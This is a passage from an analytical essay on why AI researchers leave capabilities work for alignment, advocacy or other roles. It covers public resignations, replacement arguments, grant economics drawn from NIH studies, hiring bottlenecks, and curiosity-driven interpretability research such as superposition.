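The remark to *Time* appears in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (Goertzel, 2026), a hostile account by an AI researcher who doubts that Coxon's work alarmed him at all. Goertzel argues that Coxon was worried about AI long before he trained a language model, and that he joined the labs to change them from within. Goertzel cites a 2021 fellowship at a London college for people who want to change politics and a 2022 scholarship of about $20,000 from the foundation behind Coefficient Giving, but admits that the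 records of individual scholarships no longer seem to be public. Even if Coxon received the scholarship, it shows an early interest in the long-term future and is weak evidence of why he took the jobs. But if Goertzel is right about the early worry, Coxon did capabilities research for three years despite it, so worry about AI in general was not enough to make him stop.

Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team about ten days before Coxon's announcement to join METR, an independent organisation that assesses how safe AI companies' systems are. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), he argues that competition leads every frontier company to put too little effort into safety. He also fears that a company could lose control of its systems without the public knowing. He wants to show that outsiders can check what the companies do, since he doubts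 that governments will restrain an industry they cannot see into. He therefore had a reason to join METR as well as reasons to leave Anthropic. Because he already worked on safety, his move isn't a switch into alignment.

Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, did reinforcement learning research on models that operate computers, and later led a research infrastructure team. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) attributes the decision to leave partly to losing confidence that Anthropic's existence made the world better off. Employees who trust Anthropic more than its rivals have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, which makes compromises on safety easier to justify. Zarkesh was disturbed by how reluctant the company seemed to risk falling behind.

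Zarkesh spent the next three months in hundreds of conversations with employees of other labs, people in AI safety and journalists, and announced no new post in alignment. So far, Zarkesh has left capabilities work and argued publicly about how the labs should slow down together. The letter also shows that unease can grow after the decision it is supposed to explain. Zarkesh had reservations before leaving but became much surer of them afterward, and only then recognised the extent of the motivated reasoning. An interview on Zarkesh's last day at Anthropic would probably have produced a milder account.

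### Why the unease led elsewhere

Two of the three had worked on capabilities, and neither went into alignment. Their complaints help explain why. Coxon and Zarkesh worry mainly about a race between companies, which a better method for training honest models would not end. Someone with that worry has more reason to try to persuade the public, governments or former colleagues than to do alignment research. In 2023 Bengio worried mainly about how to control AI agents, which is a technical problem, so technical research was a natural response.

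Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and used to manage Benton, publicly agreed with Coxon's warning. He puts the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent and says Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, but he has kept his job. Stanciuc thinks the two men drew opposite conclusions from the same reasoning, but their jobs also differed. Coxon's pretraining work made models more capable, so his fear gave him a reason to stop, while Hubinger was already working on alignment and had a reason to continue.

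Unease can also lead safety researchers to leave the field. Mrinank Sharma, who headed Anthropic's safeguards research team, resigned in February 2026. Gizmodo's *Anthropic AI Safety Researcher Has Held the Situation, Listened* describes his letter to colleagues as deeply concerned but vague about the cause. He planned to write, study poetry and move back to Britain.

The largest move from capabilities to safety in these accounts was an internal reassignment. Zarkesh credits Anthropic with recently moving a substantial number of capabilities researchers towards safety. If they stay there and work on alignment, they will have switched in the strict sense, which neither Coxon nor Zarkesh has done. But their employer's decision could explain the change even if none of them felt uneasy. Some may have asked to move because they were worried, while others may have accepted a new assignment.

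These few public statements cannot show how often unease leads researchers into alignment work. Most people who share the worry don't resign over it. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier labs signed a letter calling for tools to slow the automated development of AI, according to Nolan. Even if 30 of them had left by the autumn, nearly 98 percent would have stayed. Some signatories may not have been uneasy about their own work, since a person can want the whole industry to slow down and still think their own project is harmless.

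People who resign publicly are also unusual. They want to warn others, so many of them go on to advocacy. Uneasy pretraining researchers who transfer to an interpretability team at the same company have no resignation to announce, so public cases probably understate how many move into alignment. These cases must also miss people who left for a bank or a games company without comment. A better study would ask everyone who left a capabilities team in a given year what they did next, including those who stayed with the same employer.

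### Bengio's appeal to leave

On 8 October 2026, Bengio publicly asked researchers to act on their unease. *Bengio: ‘If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies’* (Bengio, 2026) addresses the people he trained and those who trained on his work. He does not condemn those who stay, and grants that they have far more information and resources than outsiders to change things for the better. But he thinks the companies' safety efforts do too little to slow a dangerous race. He also rejects the argument that the United States must reach self-improving AI before China, and each company's belief that it alone would use such AI morally. In his view, it matters little which country or company gets there first, because none is ready to build it safely.

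Bengio also describes how unease can fail to change a researcher's work. For years he could not face the thought that his research might do harm, so he believed what he needed to believe in order to continue. Researchers can respond to this discomfort by changing their work or by deciding that the danger is remote, as Bengio did before ChatGPT. Zarkesh similarly observes that many people at Anthropic think of themselves as altruists and would find it especially painful to conclude that their work was harmful. Strong unease could therefore make some researchers less willing to examine the risk.

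Unlike Coxon, Bengio gives his readers a specific place to work, his nonprofit LawZero. He says that the governments of Canada and Germany committed more than $200 million to it that month, and that it now needs time and people. For a researcher who is uneasy about capabilities work but not drawn to any particular alternative, such an offer might determine whether they move to alignment research or to medical AI. Bengio has an interest in the outcome because he is recruiting for his own organisation. But he believed the labs were dangerous before LawZero existed, so recruitment is unlikely to be his main reason for believing it.

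Even if Bengio's appeal succeeds, it might move few capabilities researchers into safety work. He addresses people who put safety first, and many of them already work on safety inside the companies. If they joined LawZero, they would change employers but not topics, much as Benton did.

### Carlsmith's case for joining

Joe Carlsmith, the philosopher who gave the talk on power-seeking AI, had many of the same fears but moved in the other direction, joining an AI lab. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025), he announced that he would help design the character of Anthropic's AI model Claude and the written principles that guide it. He had spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, the funder since renamed Coefficient Giving, where he led a team that studied AI risk among other questions. He did not switch from capabilities research, but his reasoning applies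 to anyone deciding whether to stay at a lab.

Carlsmith puts the probability that AI destroys humanity's whole future in double digits and thinks Anthropic could play an important part in this. He believes that no company has an adequate plan for building superintelligence, and that the technology's medical and economic benefits don't currently justify the danger. He sees only one acceptable reason for trying to build it now, which is that someone else will otherwise do so. He notes that even this can be a bad excuse if people really just want to be part of the action. He would prefer a coordinated, enforceable halt until researchers understand far better how to proceed safely.

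He nevertheless separates three questions that critics of the labs often combine. The first is whether anyone should be building superintelligence, and he thinks a wiser world would forbid it for now. The second is whether the world is better off with Anthropic in it, and he leans towards yes, though he is less sure than he would like to be. The third is whether his own work there would do good, which it could even if the company did harm overall, just as an honest inspector can be useful in a bad factory. He concedes that an extra employee should by default expect to strengthen whatever an institution already does, so anyone claiming to be an exception has to look closely at the particular job.

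He argues that Anthropic, as a frontier lab, can do things that outsiders mostly cannot. Its staff can run alignment experiments on the most capable models, publish evidence of frightening behaviour, set an example of good practice and strengthen calls for regulation. He judges that these benefits outweigh the harm of Anthropic's part in speeding up the race. He feels worse about AI development when he imagines it without Anthropic, but warns that this exercise can mislead unless one also imagines what all of Anthropic's staff would be doing instead.

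Some critics believe that people worried about AI should focus on slowing it down, and that they can do this better from outside the labs. Carlsmith replies that a slowdown is useful mainly because it gives technical safety research more time, so somebody has to do that research, and that a lab's own evidence of danger can help bring about a slowdown. His answer is weaker on the complaint that Anthropic already employs too many of the field's best people. He accepts that he will add to the problem because he thinks his particular project suits him best there.

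He also worried that the job would affect what he says and believes. Before joining, he agreed with Anthropic that it would approve what he wrote about his work there, and that he could otherwise publish freely if he made clear he spoke for himself. He had already published his main views on AI, so readers can check whether they later change. The conflict created by owning company shares is harder to deal with. A commenter on the post argued that someone who helps judge whether a model is safe should not own shares that would lose value if it were judged unsafe. Carlsmith agreed that the conflict was real, but planned to accept the shares for the time being and reconsider later.

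The case is weakest for decisions that would badly hurt the company's business. Carlsmith himself distrusts any plan that relies on Anthropic to do the right thing when that would cripple it commercially. A year later, Zarkesh had seen the company make some real sacrifices, including delaying its next large training run, but still thought it was too reluctant to risk its lead. Neither account settles whether Anthropic does more good than harm, but they suggest that an employee should expect more influence over research and published evidence than over whether the company stays in the race.

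### Would someone more careless take the job?

Many uneasy researchers stay because they expect a less careful person would replace them. Benton describes safety researchers who feel caught between giving up their place to someone less conscientious and taking part in enormous harm. Whether this is a good reason to stay depends on who the replacement would be and what the researcher would do after leaving.

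An invented example shows how much these two things matter. Suppose we could score a person's yearly effect on AI risk, with positive scores for reducing it and negative scores for increasing it. The effect of leaving is then

(replacement's score − leaver's score in the old job) + score of the leaver's next work.

In the table, the researcher's old capabilities job scores −10 and safety work at the lab scores +10. Alignment work at a nonprofit scores only +6 because the nonprofit lacks access to the newest models. A job outside AI scores 0.

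| Who leaves | Who takes over | Leaver quits AI | Leaver does alignment work at a nonprofit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities researcher (−10) | Someone just like the leaver (−10) | 0 | +6 |
| Capabilities researcher (−10) | Someone less careful (−13) | −3 | +3 |
| Capabilities researcher (−10) | Someone slower (−7) | +3 | +9 |
| Safety researcher (+10) | Someone nearly as good (+8) | −2 | +4 |
| Safety researcher (+10) | Someone much weaker (+2) | −8 | −2 |

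On these numbers, the replacement argument can justify a safety researcher's decision to stay, because replacing them with a weak successor would lose more than the nonprofit would gain. The argument is much weaker for the capabilities researcher. Quitting AI does slight harm if the successor is careless, but switching into alignment helps in all three cases and would do harm only if the successor scored below −16. A capabilities researcher who stays because "someone else would do it" has overlooked switching and compared staying only with leaving the field.

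The same argument applies to the new job. The table leaves out the possibility that someone else would have done the nonprofit's work. If the nonprofit would otherwise have hired someone who scored +5, the leaver adds only 1 point. A capabilities researcher with a less careful successor would then do slight harm by switching (−3 + 1 = −2), unless the displaced candidate found equally useful work. So a switch helps most when alignment organisations cannot fill their posts or when the switcher brings a rare skill.

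The number of people who leave matters too. When one pretraining researcher resigns, a company with many good applicants can probably hire someone very similar, so leaving the old job contributes almost nothing to the total. If a quarter of the team resigned together, the company would have to hire weaker researchers or work more slowly. This favours appeals to many researchers at once, such as Bengio's. However, the people most likely to answer an appeal to those who "prioritize safety" are safety staff, whose departure does the most damage according to the table. If many of them left while the capabilities teams stayed, the lab could become more dangerous.

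A resignation can also have effects that don't depend on who fills the job. Mills reports that Coxon's announcement had over 115 million views within days. It prompted Benton to publish his own reasons sooner than he had planned, and Hubinger and his colleague Samuel Marks to confirm publicly how worried Anthropic's researchers are. A pretraining researcher four months into the job probably could not have achieved this by staying. But Hubinger and Marks issued their warnings without resigning, so senior staff may be able to inform the public while keeping their access to the models.

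The companies also use the replacement argument when they say that a less responsible rival would lead if they stopped. Zarkesh objects that this gives their employees a motive to think badly of rivals. As Zarkesh saw other labs come to share Anthropic's concerns, helping Anthropic stay ahead of them became harder to justify. In the table, someone who wants to stay can do so with a clear conscience by imagining a careless enough successor, and nobody can check that score in advance. Someone who has already resigned is tempted instead to assume that the successor will be just as careful as they were.

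## How far do money and job openings explain the moves?

Bengio could invite uneasy researchers to LawZero in October 2026 because Canada and Germany had just promised it funding. Without such funding, he would have had few posts to offer. But a funded post can attract a researcher because it pays better than the old one, or it can simply let someone who already wanted to move afford to do so. The difference matters to funders because someone who came for the pay may leave when another topic pays more.

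### Pay as a motive and pay as a means

In the earlier formula for the value of switching, V = p × H × r − C, lost pay is part of C. In an invented example, C equals five years' work for each of two researchers, and lost pay accounts for three of those years. One is worried about AI and expects a benefit worth four years' work from switching, while the other isn't worried and expects none.

| Offer | C | V for the worried researcher | V for the unconcerned colleague |
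|---|---|---|---|
| No money | 5 | −1 | −5 |
| A grant that replaces the lost pay | 2 | +2 | −2 |
| A post that pays far better than the old one | −1 | +5 | +1 |

The grant leads only the worried researcher to switch, because it removes an obstacle but gives no new reason to move. The well-paid post leads both to switch, though the colleague, who sees no value in the work itself, does so only for the pay. A year later, an outsider couldn't use the lab's staff page to distinguish their motives, because it shows the same job and starting date for both.

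An interviewer could distinguish researchers drawn by money from those drawn by the work by asking what each did before the money arrived. Someone who spent evenings on alignment experiments for a year without pay wanted to do the work, whatever the later salary. The interviewer could also ask which offers each person turned down. If a researcher chose an alignment post at a nonprofit over a better-paid job making models faster, pay cannot have decided it. Coxon's decision to give up his Anthropic shares is similar evidence, though he went into advocacy rather than alignment research.

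A researcher who goes back to computer vision when an alignment grant ends may never have cared about alignment, or may have cared a great deal and run out of money. A better test of their interest is which topic they choose when grants for both are available on similar terms.

The earlier comparison of applicants just above and just below a cutoff would also work for grants. It would show whether the money mattered but not how, since some applicants wanted the grant for the research and others for the income. Rejected applicants who carried on anyway would be the most interesting group, because they evidently needed neither the pay nor the help.

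Among newcomers, 30 percent of MATS alumni would have taken part without a stipend, so money was not their reason for joining. The other 70 percent could include people who wanted to do the work just as much but needed money for rent.

### Hobbhahn's grant

Marius Hobbhahn's account of founding Apollo Research clearly shows how money can make a move possible. In 2022, seven years after he first took an interest in AI safety, he received a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports individuals and small projects, and began safety research alongside his doctorate. He then paused the doctorate, took part in MATS in early 2023 and started Apollo with philanthropic funding.

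Hobbhahn says he had really wanted to do this work but kept asking himself whether it was financially responsible and what would happen to a stable career. Once he had the grant, those concerns no longer seemed like a big deal, and "there was no excuse anymore". His motive was much older than the grant, so the grant cannot have been its source.

Hobbhahn writes that the grant also motivated him because somebody else thought he was good enough to bet money on. A salary from a rich relative would not have had this effect. A grant provides an expert's opinion of the applicant as well as money, so part of its effect may come from the kind of encouragement that others received from mentors and friends. A funder could try to separate the two effects by telling some promising applicants that they had ranked highly but that the money had run out, then counting how many went ahead anyway.

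Hobbhahn's living costs as a doctoral student were probably modest. For a professor with a laboratory, the same worries would involve other people's salaries.

Risk was part of what held him back, and a funder can reduce risk without raising anyone's income. One proposal would insure people who want to start AI safety training projects. If the project fails and the founder cannot find another decent job, the funder pays $2,000 to $5,000 a month for up to five years, or at most $300,000 per person. If one founder in ten claimed $5,000 a month for six months, the average cost would be only $3,000 per founder. A version for researchers would also be a useful test, because those who succeed in their new topic would receive nothing, so hardly anyone would sign up for the money.

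### What it costs to move a biomedical scientist

Nobody has measured how much money it takes to get a machine learning researcher to switch into alignment work. The best measurement for any group of scientists comes from medicine, where Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, used US National Institutes of Health (NIH) records to estimate how willing scientists are to change direction in exchange for funding.

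Scientists can apply to the NIH for funding in two main ways. In open competitions, they propose whatever they like within the agency's broad mission. In a request for applications, the NIH sets money aside for a subject it has chosen, such as new technology for studying microbes in the human body. Applicants must propose work that fits the request, and the further the subject is from their earlier work, the more they have to change direction.

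Myers paired each of roughly 140,000 potential applicants with the requests they could have answered, which gave more than 20 million pairs, and recorded whether the scientist applied. To measure the distance between a scientist's work and a request, Myers used a National Library of Medicine algorithm that scores two texts as closely related if both make heavy use of terms that are rare elsewhere. A paper and a request that both mention dengue many times are closer than two that both mention cells.

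The effect of money is hard to see in the raw data because a generous request attracts more rivals, which keeps some scientists away. Myers first predicted each scientist's chance of applying from the size of the fund, the subject's similarity to their work and other features of the request. Myers then added up everyone else's predicted chances to estimate the competition each scientist could expect, and included that estimate in the final model alongside money and similarity. In one version, accounting for competition raised the estimated effect of money by about 70 percent.

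Even after this correction, similarity mattered much more than money. In the online appendix, Myers reports several versions of the model that measure both in standard deviations, a measure of how widely something varies. In the versions that account for competition, a one-standard-deviation change in similarity had three to six times the effect of a one-standard-deviation change in money. Myers concludes in the published abstract that even a small change of direction "requires a substantial amount of funding in expectation".

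The effect of similarity was also concentrated among the scientists already closest to the subject, so targeted money mostly attracted people who barely had to change their research. *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), the American Economic Association's summary of the study, reports that being in the top 1 percent for similarity to a request had roughly 100 times the effect on applying of being at the 80th percentile.

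This may explain why the NIH did not have to pay much more for the applications it received. Myers compared awards to the same scientists and found that the targeted ones were about 22 percent larger in the first year and 12 percent larger over the life of the grant. A premium of that size could be enough to attract someone already working on a closely related subject. Myers also found that the scientists who pursued targeted grants were more productive, which may more than make up for the extra cost to funders.

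### An alignment grant call on the same terms

Suppose 10,000 machine learning researchers were eligible for an alignment grant and responded as Myers's scientists did. The average chance that a scientist applied to any given request was about 1 in 1,800, so an ordinary call would draw five or six applications. If the funder offered one standard deviation more money, about four more people would apply. If the funder instead chose a subject one standard deviation closer to the researchers' existing work, 17 or 18 more would apply.

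A funder who wants many applicants should therefore put more effort into the wording of the call than into the size of the prize. A call for "new methods of detecting deception in language models" might interest only the few people who already work on that problem. A call inviting vision researchers to adapt their own tools for finding hidden features in a network would reach more people, but each would have to change their work less. Myers's results also suggest that money alone would do little to move the many authors who now work on safety with familiar tools towards research on scheming or biological risk.

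The appendix also expresses the price of changing topics as a multiple of expected grant funding. It describes a scientist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys. Of three possible next projects, the closest is a dengue vaccine and the second closest is a vaccine for a monkey virus related to HIV. These two are roughly one standard deviation apart, and the scientist would need about four times the expected grant funding to be as happy with the second. The exact multiple deserves some caution because it appeared in a draft, whose abstract is reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), but the abstract of the published article does not repeat it.

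"Expected" funding means the size of a grant times the chance of winning it. A $300,000 grant with a 25 percent chance of success is worth $75,000 in this sense, and four times that is $300,000. The funder of an alignment call could reach this figure in several ways:

| Grant | Chance of winning | Expected funding |
|---|---|---|
| $300,000 for the researcher's usual topic | 25% | $75,000 |
| $1.2 million for alignment | 25% | $300,000 |
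| $600,000 for alignment | 50% | $300,000 |
| $300,000 for alignment | 100% | $300,000 |

An invitation that guarantees an ordinary grant could be as attractive as a competition for an enormous one. FAR.AI, the nonprofit that runs alignment workshops, does something fairly close to this. According to its page *Grantmaking*, it has $12 million from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) for academics and independent researchers, and considers only people nominated by experts with a strong track record. That sum would pay for 40 grants of $300,000 but only 10 of $1.2 million. The drawback of requiring nominations is that a vision researcher with no friends in alignment is unlikely to get one.

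Moving from machine translation to the study of scheming models is a much bigger change than moving from one vaccine to another. A move of two equal steps would take seven times the usual funding if each step adds the same amount of money, or sixteen times if each step multiplies the funding needed by four. Myers's data provide little evidence about which is right for large moves, because so few scientists made them.

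### Why the comparison with medicine is uncertain

Some of the cost of changing subjects in Myers's study is equipment. Individual biomedical instruments often cost more than $100,000, and many are useless for a different subject. A machine learning researcher can usually keep the same computers and much of the same code. Specialised knowledge is hard to replace in both fields, but equipment should cost less for a move into alignment.

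Machine learning researchers have more alternatives than biomedical scientists, which makes them harder to attract with grants. A biomedical scientist who ignored a targeted request for grant applications could still apply to the open competitions. A machine learning researcher can do the equivalent, but can often also join a frontier lab for a salary that few university grants could match. An alignment funder who wants to keep such a person in academic research competes with that offer as well as with other grants.

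Researchers' opinions of the topic matter even more. NIH staff told Myers that they used targeted requests to fund areas where the agency had no active grants. Scientists may have neglected those areas because they found them dull or unpromising, and if so, part of the measured price was compensation for working on an unattractive subject. Other requests followed the wishes of Congress, which tend to favour diseases that do more harm and offer better scientific opportunities, so those subjects may have been unusually attractive. Potential applicants for alignment work also differ in how attractive they find the subject. Someone who fears a catastrophe might accept a pay cut to work on it, while someone who regards the fear as science fiction might want far more than a fourfold increase.

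Finally, Myers measured applications, and a lasting change of topic probably takes more money. A scientist who answers one request may run the new project alongside the old ones and drop it when the grant ends, which would not count as a switch in the strict sense. Some grants may change a scientist's work even less than the application suggests. In *How Competition for Funding Impacts Scientific Practice*, researchers in several countries describe tailoring topics and methods to what they think will win, and one says that large proposals can generate income, a small part of which then pays for the research the scientist cares about. A health researcher quoted in *How scientists interpret and address funding criteria* says, "You position yourself where the funding is." These remarks show that money can redirect a proposal more easily than a career, though how much of alignment's growth comes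 from this kind of opportunism is a separate question.

### Bigger grants, or different applicants

Researchers seem to change direction very little when a funder gives them more money and lets them decide how to spend it. In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) asked a nationally representative sample of US professors in all major fields to imagine receiving a grant that they could spend on any project, with the amount and duration varied at random. The professors then said how the grant would change their work, with options that included riskier projects and projects less related to their current work.

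Larger grants made professors more likely to expand their ongoing projects, and smaller ones made them more likely to explore. Longer grants encouraged risk-taking only among professors with tenure, who cannot easily lose their jobs. But changing a grant's size or length by a realistic amount, about 15 to 30 percent, altered the chance of choosing a given strategy by only one or two percentage points.

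But the professors cared a good deal about which grant they got. On average, they would give up about $50,000 to extend a grant by a year, and they valued a 1 percent increase in money nearly four times as much as a 1 percent increase in time. Myers and Tham conclude that a grant's design mainly affects who applies. For alignment, this suggests that generous terms would attract different people, perhaps those with expensive laboratories, more than they would change what any one recipient does. But the grants were hypothetical and had no required topic, so the result applies more to unrestricted funding than to grants only for alignment work.

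Funders can also remove specific obstacles to changing topics. An August notice from the NIH (2025) bars applicants from including preliminary data and requires them to describe their change in research direction. In most grant competitions, established specialists have an advantage over newcomers because they can show early results. The ban reduces that advantage without increasing the size of anyone's grant. An alignment funder could adopt the same rule at almost no cost.

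Even the NIH does not yet know whether targeted calls produce research that would not otherwise have happened. Myers (2023), in *Experimentation at NIH*, lists this among the questions the agency could settle with experiments. An alignment funder could run such an experiment quite cheaply by inviting a random half of 400 suitable machine learning researchers to apply, then comparing what the two halves publish over the next five years. If it asked all 400 beforehand how much they worried about AI, it could also see whether the money mainly attracted people who already wanted to switch.

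### How much money there is now

Funding for AI safety grew quickly in 2025 and 2026. Some of the figures below come from *ai safety funder bulletin*, which collects philanthropic funders' announcements. Longview and Macroscopic Ventures are philanthropic organisations, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund makes grants to projects meant to protect humanity's long-term future.

| Source of money | Amount | What the figure covers |
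|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving's field-building team | over $150 million | Given in 2025 |
| Longview | over $60 million | Directed to grantees in 2025, more than twice the 2024 figure |
| UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project | about £15 million | Available for research grants at its launch in July 2025 |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $100 million | Planned for 2026 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $20–40 million | Planned for 2026 |
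| Canada and Germany, to LawZero | over $200 million | Committed in October 2026 |

Longview's own running total rose from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million in June 2026. At that pace, it would direct about $350 million in 2026, almost six times as much as in 2025.

These sums cannot be added together because some are plans, some cover several years, and the same dollar can appear twice when one funder supports another. Much of the money will also never reach machine learning researchers who want to change topic. Coefficient Giving's field-building team pays for courses, conferences, university groups and fellowships, mostly for people earlier in their careers. The Alignment Project and LawZero come closer to offering what an established researcher needs, which is a job or a grant for a research group.

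The recent surge in funding came too late to start the growth in safety papers. The number at leading conferences more than tripled in 2024, before most of the funding in the table existed. Smaller grants were available earlier, and some of the new papers surely depended on them. Funders may even have expanded because they saw good researchers looking for support. The LawZero commitment is so recent that the moves it pays for have hardly begun.

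### Who gains and who loses pay

A researcher's pay after a switch depends more on the type of employer than on the research topic. Frontier labs pay far more than universities and governments do, and usually more than nonprofits. They often add shares that can be worth more than the salary.

| Move | Usual effect on pay |
|---|---|
| From a capabilities team to an alignment team at the same lab | Little change, and the researcher keeps any shares |
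| From a capabilities team at a lab to a nonprofit | A loss, including shares that have not vested |
| From a capabilities team at a lab to a government institute or university | A large loss |
| From a university to an alignment team at a lab | A large gain |
| From another topic to alignment within a university | Little change in salary, since grants mainly pay for staff, students and computing |

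The people in the second and third rows must have had some motive other than pay. In the first row, pay hardly affects the decision, so a worried capabilities researcher would give up the least pay by transferring internally. That makes it more surprising if few ask to transfer, though such transfers rarely become public.

University researchers who join a lab look the most likely to have moved for money. Pay may well explain why they changed employer, but it can count against their change of topic. Suppose a professor earns $200,000, and a lab offers $500,000 for alignment work and $550,000 for work on pretraining (these salaries are invented). A professor who takes the alignment post gains $300,000 a year by leaving the university but gives up $50,000 a year by choosing alignment. We can say that pay drew someone into alignment only if we know that no better-paid capabilities post was available.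 The strongest machine learning researchers can usually get such a post, but a weaker candidate, or one whose old speciality has gone out of fashion, may have had only the alignment offer.

Differences in pay could also lead academics and industry researchers to give different reasons for switching. An academic who gets a large raise by moving to a lab may play down money as a reason, whereas an engineer who leaves a lab can cite the large pay cut as evidence of other motives.

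For doctoral students, a fellowship may pay more than a stipend, but it lasts only months. Its effect on lifetime income depends mostly on what follows, and a student who leaves with a good reference and a published paper could end up at a frontier lab or without a job. The fellowship's pay is therefore weak evidence of whether a student came for the money. The student's hopes for the next job would be better evidence, but surveys seldom cover them.

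### Hundreds of applicants and months of vacancy

More money creates jobs, but a job enables a researcher to switch only if they get it. In 2026, interviewers spoke to 18 experienced professionals who had made serious efforts to enter AI safety, and to seven people who lead organisations in the field or help them hire. The professionals averaged 15 years' experience in areas such as technology, policy, law, healthcare and communications. Most were not machine learning researchers, and many wanted to work in operations, management or policy.

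Organisations told the interviewers that they received hundreds of applications for a single post, and one had 670 for a job running special projects. Yet posts stayed open for months. One applicant for a job managing a small team went through eight stages in eight months, including two work tests that took eight hours in total, several interviews with the leadership and a work trial. The applicant said a more senior post in another industry would have required less.

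Poor applications explain part of this. Some candidates had tailored their CVs so closely to the advertisement, apparently with the help of AI, that they could not talk about the experience they listed. Others had impressive careers but did badly in work trials. However, one hiring manager routinely found at least 20 people per round who seemed qualified from the start. If only one of them gets the job, at least 95 percent of these candidates are rejected.

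A shortage of people able to judge candidates would explain why jobs attract many applicants yet stay unfilled. Reading 670 applications at five minutes each, near the upper end of what the interviewers heard, takes 56 hours, and the work tests come after that. Small organisations often assign the screening to staff who have never done the job they are hiring for. Several interviewees also described preferring an empty post to a bad hire. Some recruiters looked for signs of familiarity with the AI safety community, such as the events a candidate had attended, and able outsiders are unlikely to show these signs. If these are the main obstacles, more money for salaries will attract more applicants without filling posts any faster.

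Most of the professionals had contacted the interviewers after reading an earlier article on the same problem, so people with bad experiences were probably more likely to take part. It is also unclear how far their experience applies to machine learning researchers. An alignment team can read a published researcher's work and use a short project to test whether their existing skills carry over. But someone has to supervise that project, and experienced supervisors are scarce too.

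Interviewees reported spending hundreds of hours on applications, courses and conferences, often on top of a full-time job, and at least three had left secure, well-paid posts while supporting families. Three obtained grants or paid fellowships for the transition. Seven eventually could no longer justify the effort. People who drop out at this stage may have a strong motive but lack savings, in which case those who enter the field will be richer, on average, than those who wanted to. A survey of successful switchers would miss this effect and might find that money had hardly mattered to them.

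As noted earlier, a switch helps most where a post would otherwise stay unfilled, and a long vacancy doesn't always mean that it would. If 20 qualified people applied for a job that has been empty for six months, the researcher who gets it may only be displacing the next-best candidate. A researcher who brings a grant and can supervise others adds a position.

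## Do some researchers switch out of curiosity, or because alignment is useful?

Researchers who don't fear a catastrophe may still switch into alignment because they find its problems more interesting than their old ones, or because they notice that its methods make AI products work better. In the earlier formula, switching can be worthwhile even for someone who thinks dangerous AI is impossible, as long as C, the cost of switching, is negative. C is negative when the pleasure or professional rewards of the new work outweigh everything the researcher gives up.

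### Why a trained network makes a good puzzle

Interpretability is the part of alignment with the most obvious appeal to curiosity. Engineers decide how a neural network learns, but not what it learns. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, compares this to growing a plant, where people set the conditions but don't design the structure that grows. His co-founder Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" for reverse-engineering the structure that forms in a network. In 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, he says that if an alien organism with the abilities of today's AI landed on Earth, everybody "would be falling over themselves to figure out how" it worked.

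A network is much easier to inspect than an organism. Olah (2023), in *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, lists his advantages over a neuroscientist. He can record every neuron without damaging it, look up the strength of every connection, and send a colleague an exact copy of the network. But researchers still have to work out what the numbers mean. In a network that recognises images, Olah's team recovered a small piece of a program that nobody wrote. They found a neuron that responds to cars and traced its connections back to neurons for windows and wheels. The connections excited the car neuron most when there were windows at the top and wheels at the bottom.

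Many neurons respond to several unrelated things. One explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by letting the concepts overlap. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained tiny networks to store five concepts in two dimensions. When the concepts were usually present, the network stored only the two most important ones. When each concept was absent 90 percent of the time, the network stored all five, as arrows pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

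A simplified version of the arithmetic shows why this works. If several concepts are present, the network adds their arrows. The reading for each concept is how far the total extends in that concept's direction. The table gives the readings for arrows of length 1, with concepts A to E in order around the pentagon.

| Concepts present | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
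| A and B | 1.31 | 1.31 | −0.50 | −1.62 | −0.50 |
| A and C | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

If we discard every reading below 0.35, the first two rows are correct. In the last row, we miss A and C and wrongly detect B. Such mistakes matter little when concepts are rare. If each of the five concepts appears independently 10 percent of the time, two or more appear together in only 8 percent of cases. If each appears half the time, that rises to 81 percent.

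A network with thousands of dimensions has room for vastly more arrows that barely overlap. Elhage and colleagues also found that concepts formed triangles and tetrahedra, and that they jumped between arrangements during training, a little like electrons between energy levels. The team started the project to understand neurons in larger models, but came to find the toy models "surprisingly interesting in their own right".

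Mathematicians have since taken up the puzzle. In *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) asked how many concepts can be present at once before the readings fail. They proved that if the directions are spaced as evenly as possible in d dimensions, the readings correctly identify every combination of up to roughly √d concepts, which is on the order of 100 for a layer of 10,000 neurons. They also proved a new fact about evenly spaced directions, which they expect to interest specialists in that branch of mathematics. A mathematician could enjoy this work without having any opinion about AI risk.

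### Who says they came out of curiosity?

Olah gives the clearest first-person account. In his February 2023 talk, he said he was motivated by safety and hoped that researchers could one day show that a model will never deliberately do certain things. But he was most emotionally motivated by his belief that neural networks are "full of beautiful structure", which he admitted was perhaps only semi-rational. He was also trying to interest his audience in superposition, so he had a reason to emphasise its beauty. And because he had already worked on interpretability for years, his remarks are better evidence of why he continues than of why someone else would switch.

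*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a review of interpretability research, gives scientific curiosity as a reason for the work, separate from safety. It also cites the hope of discovery, since a network trained on chess may have found ideas that no player knows. However, an earlier review, *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), lists a strong motivation towards safety as one of the two main features that distinguish the field. Both works describe the field in general, and neither is based on asking researchers why they joined.

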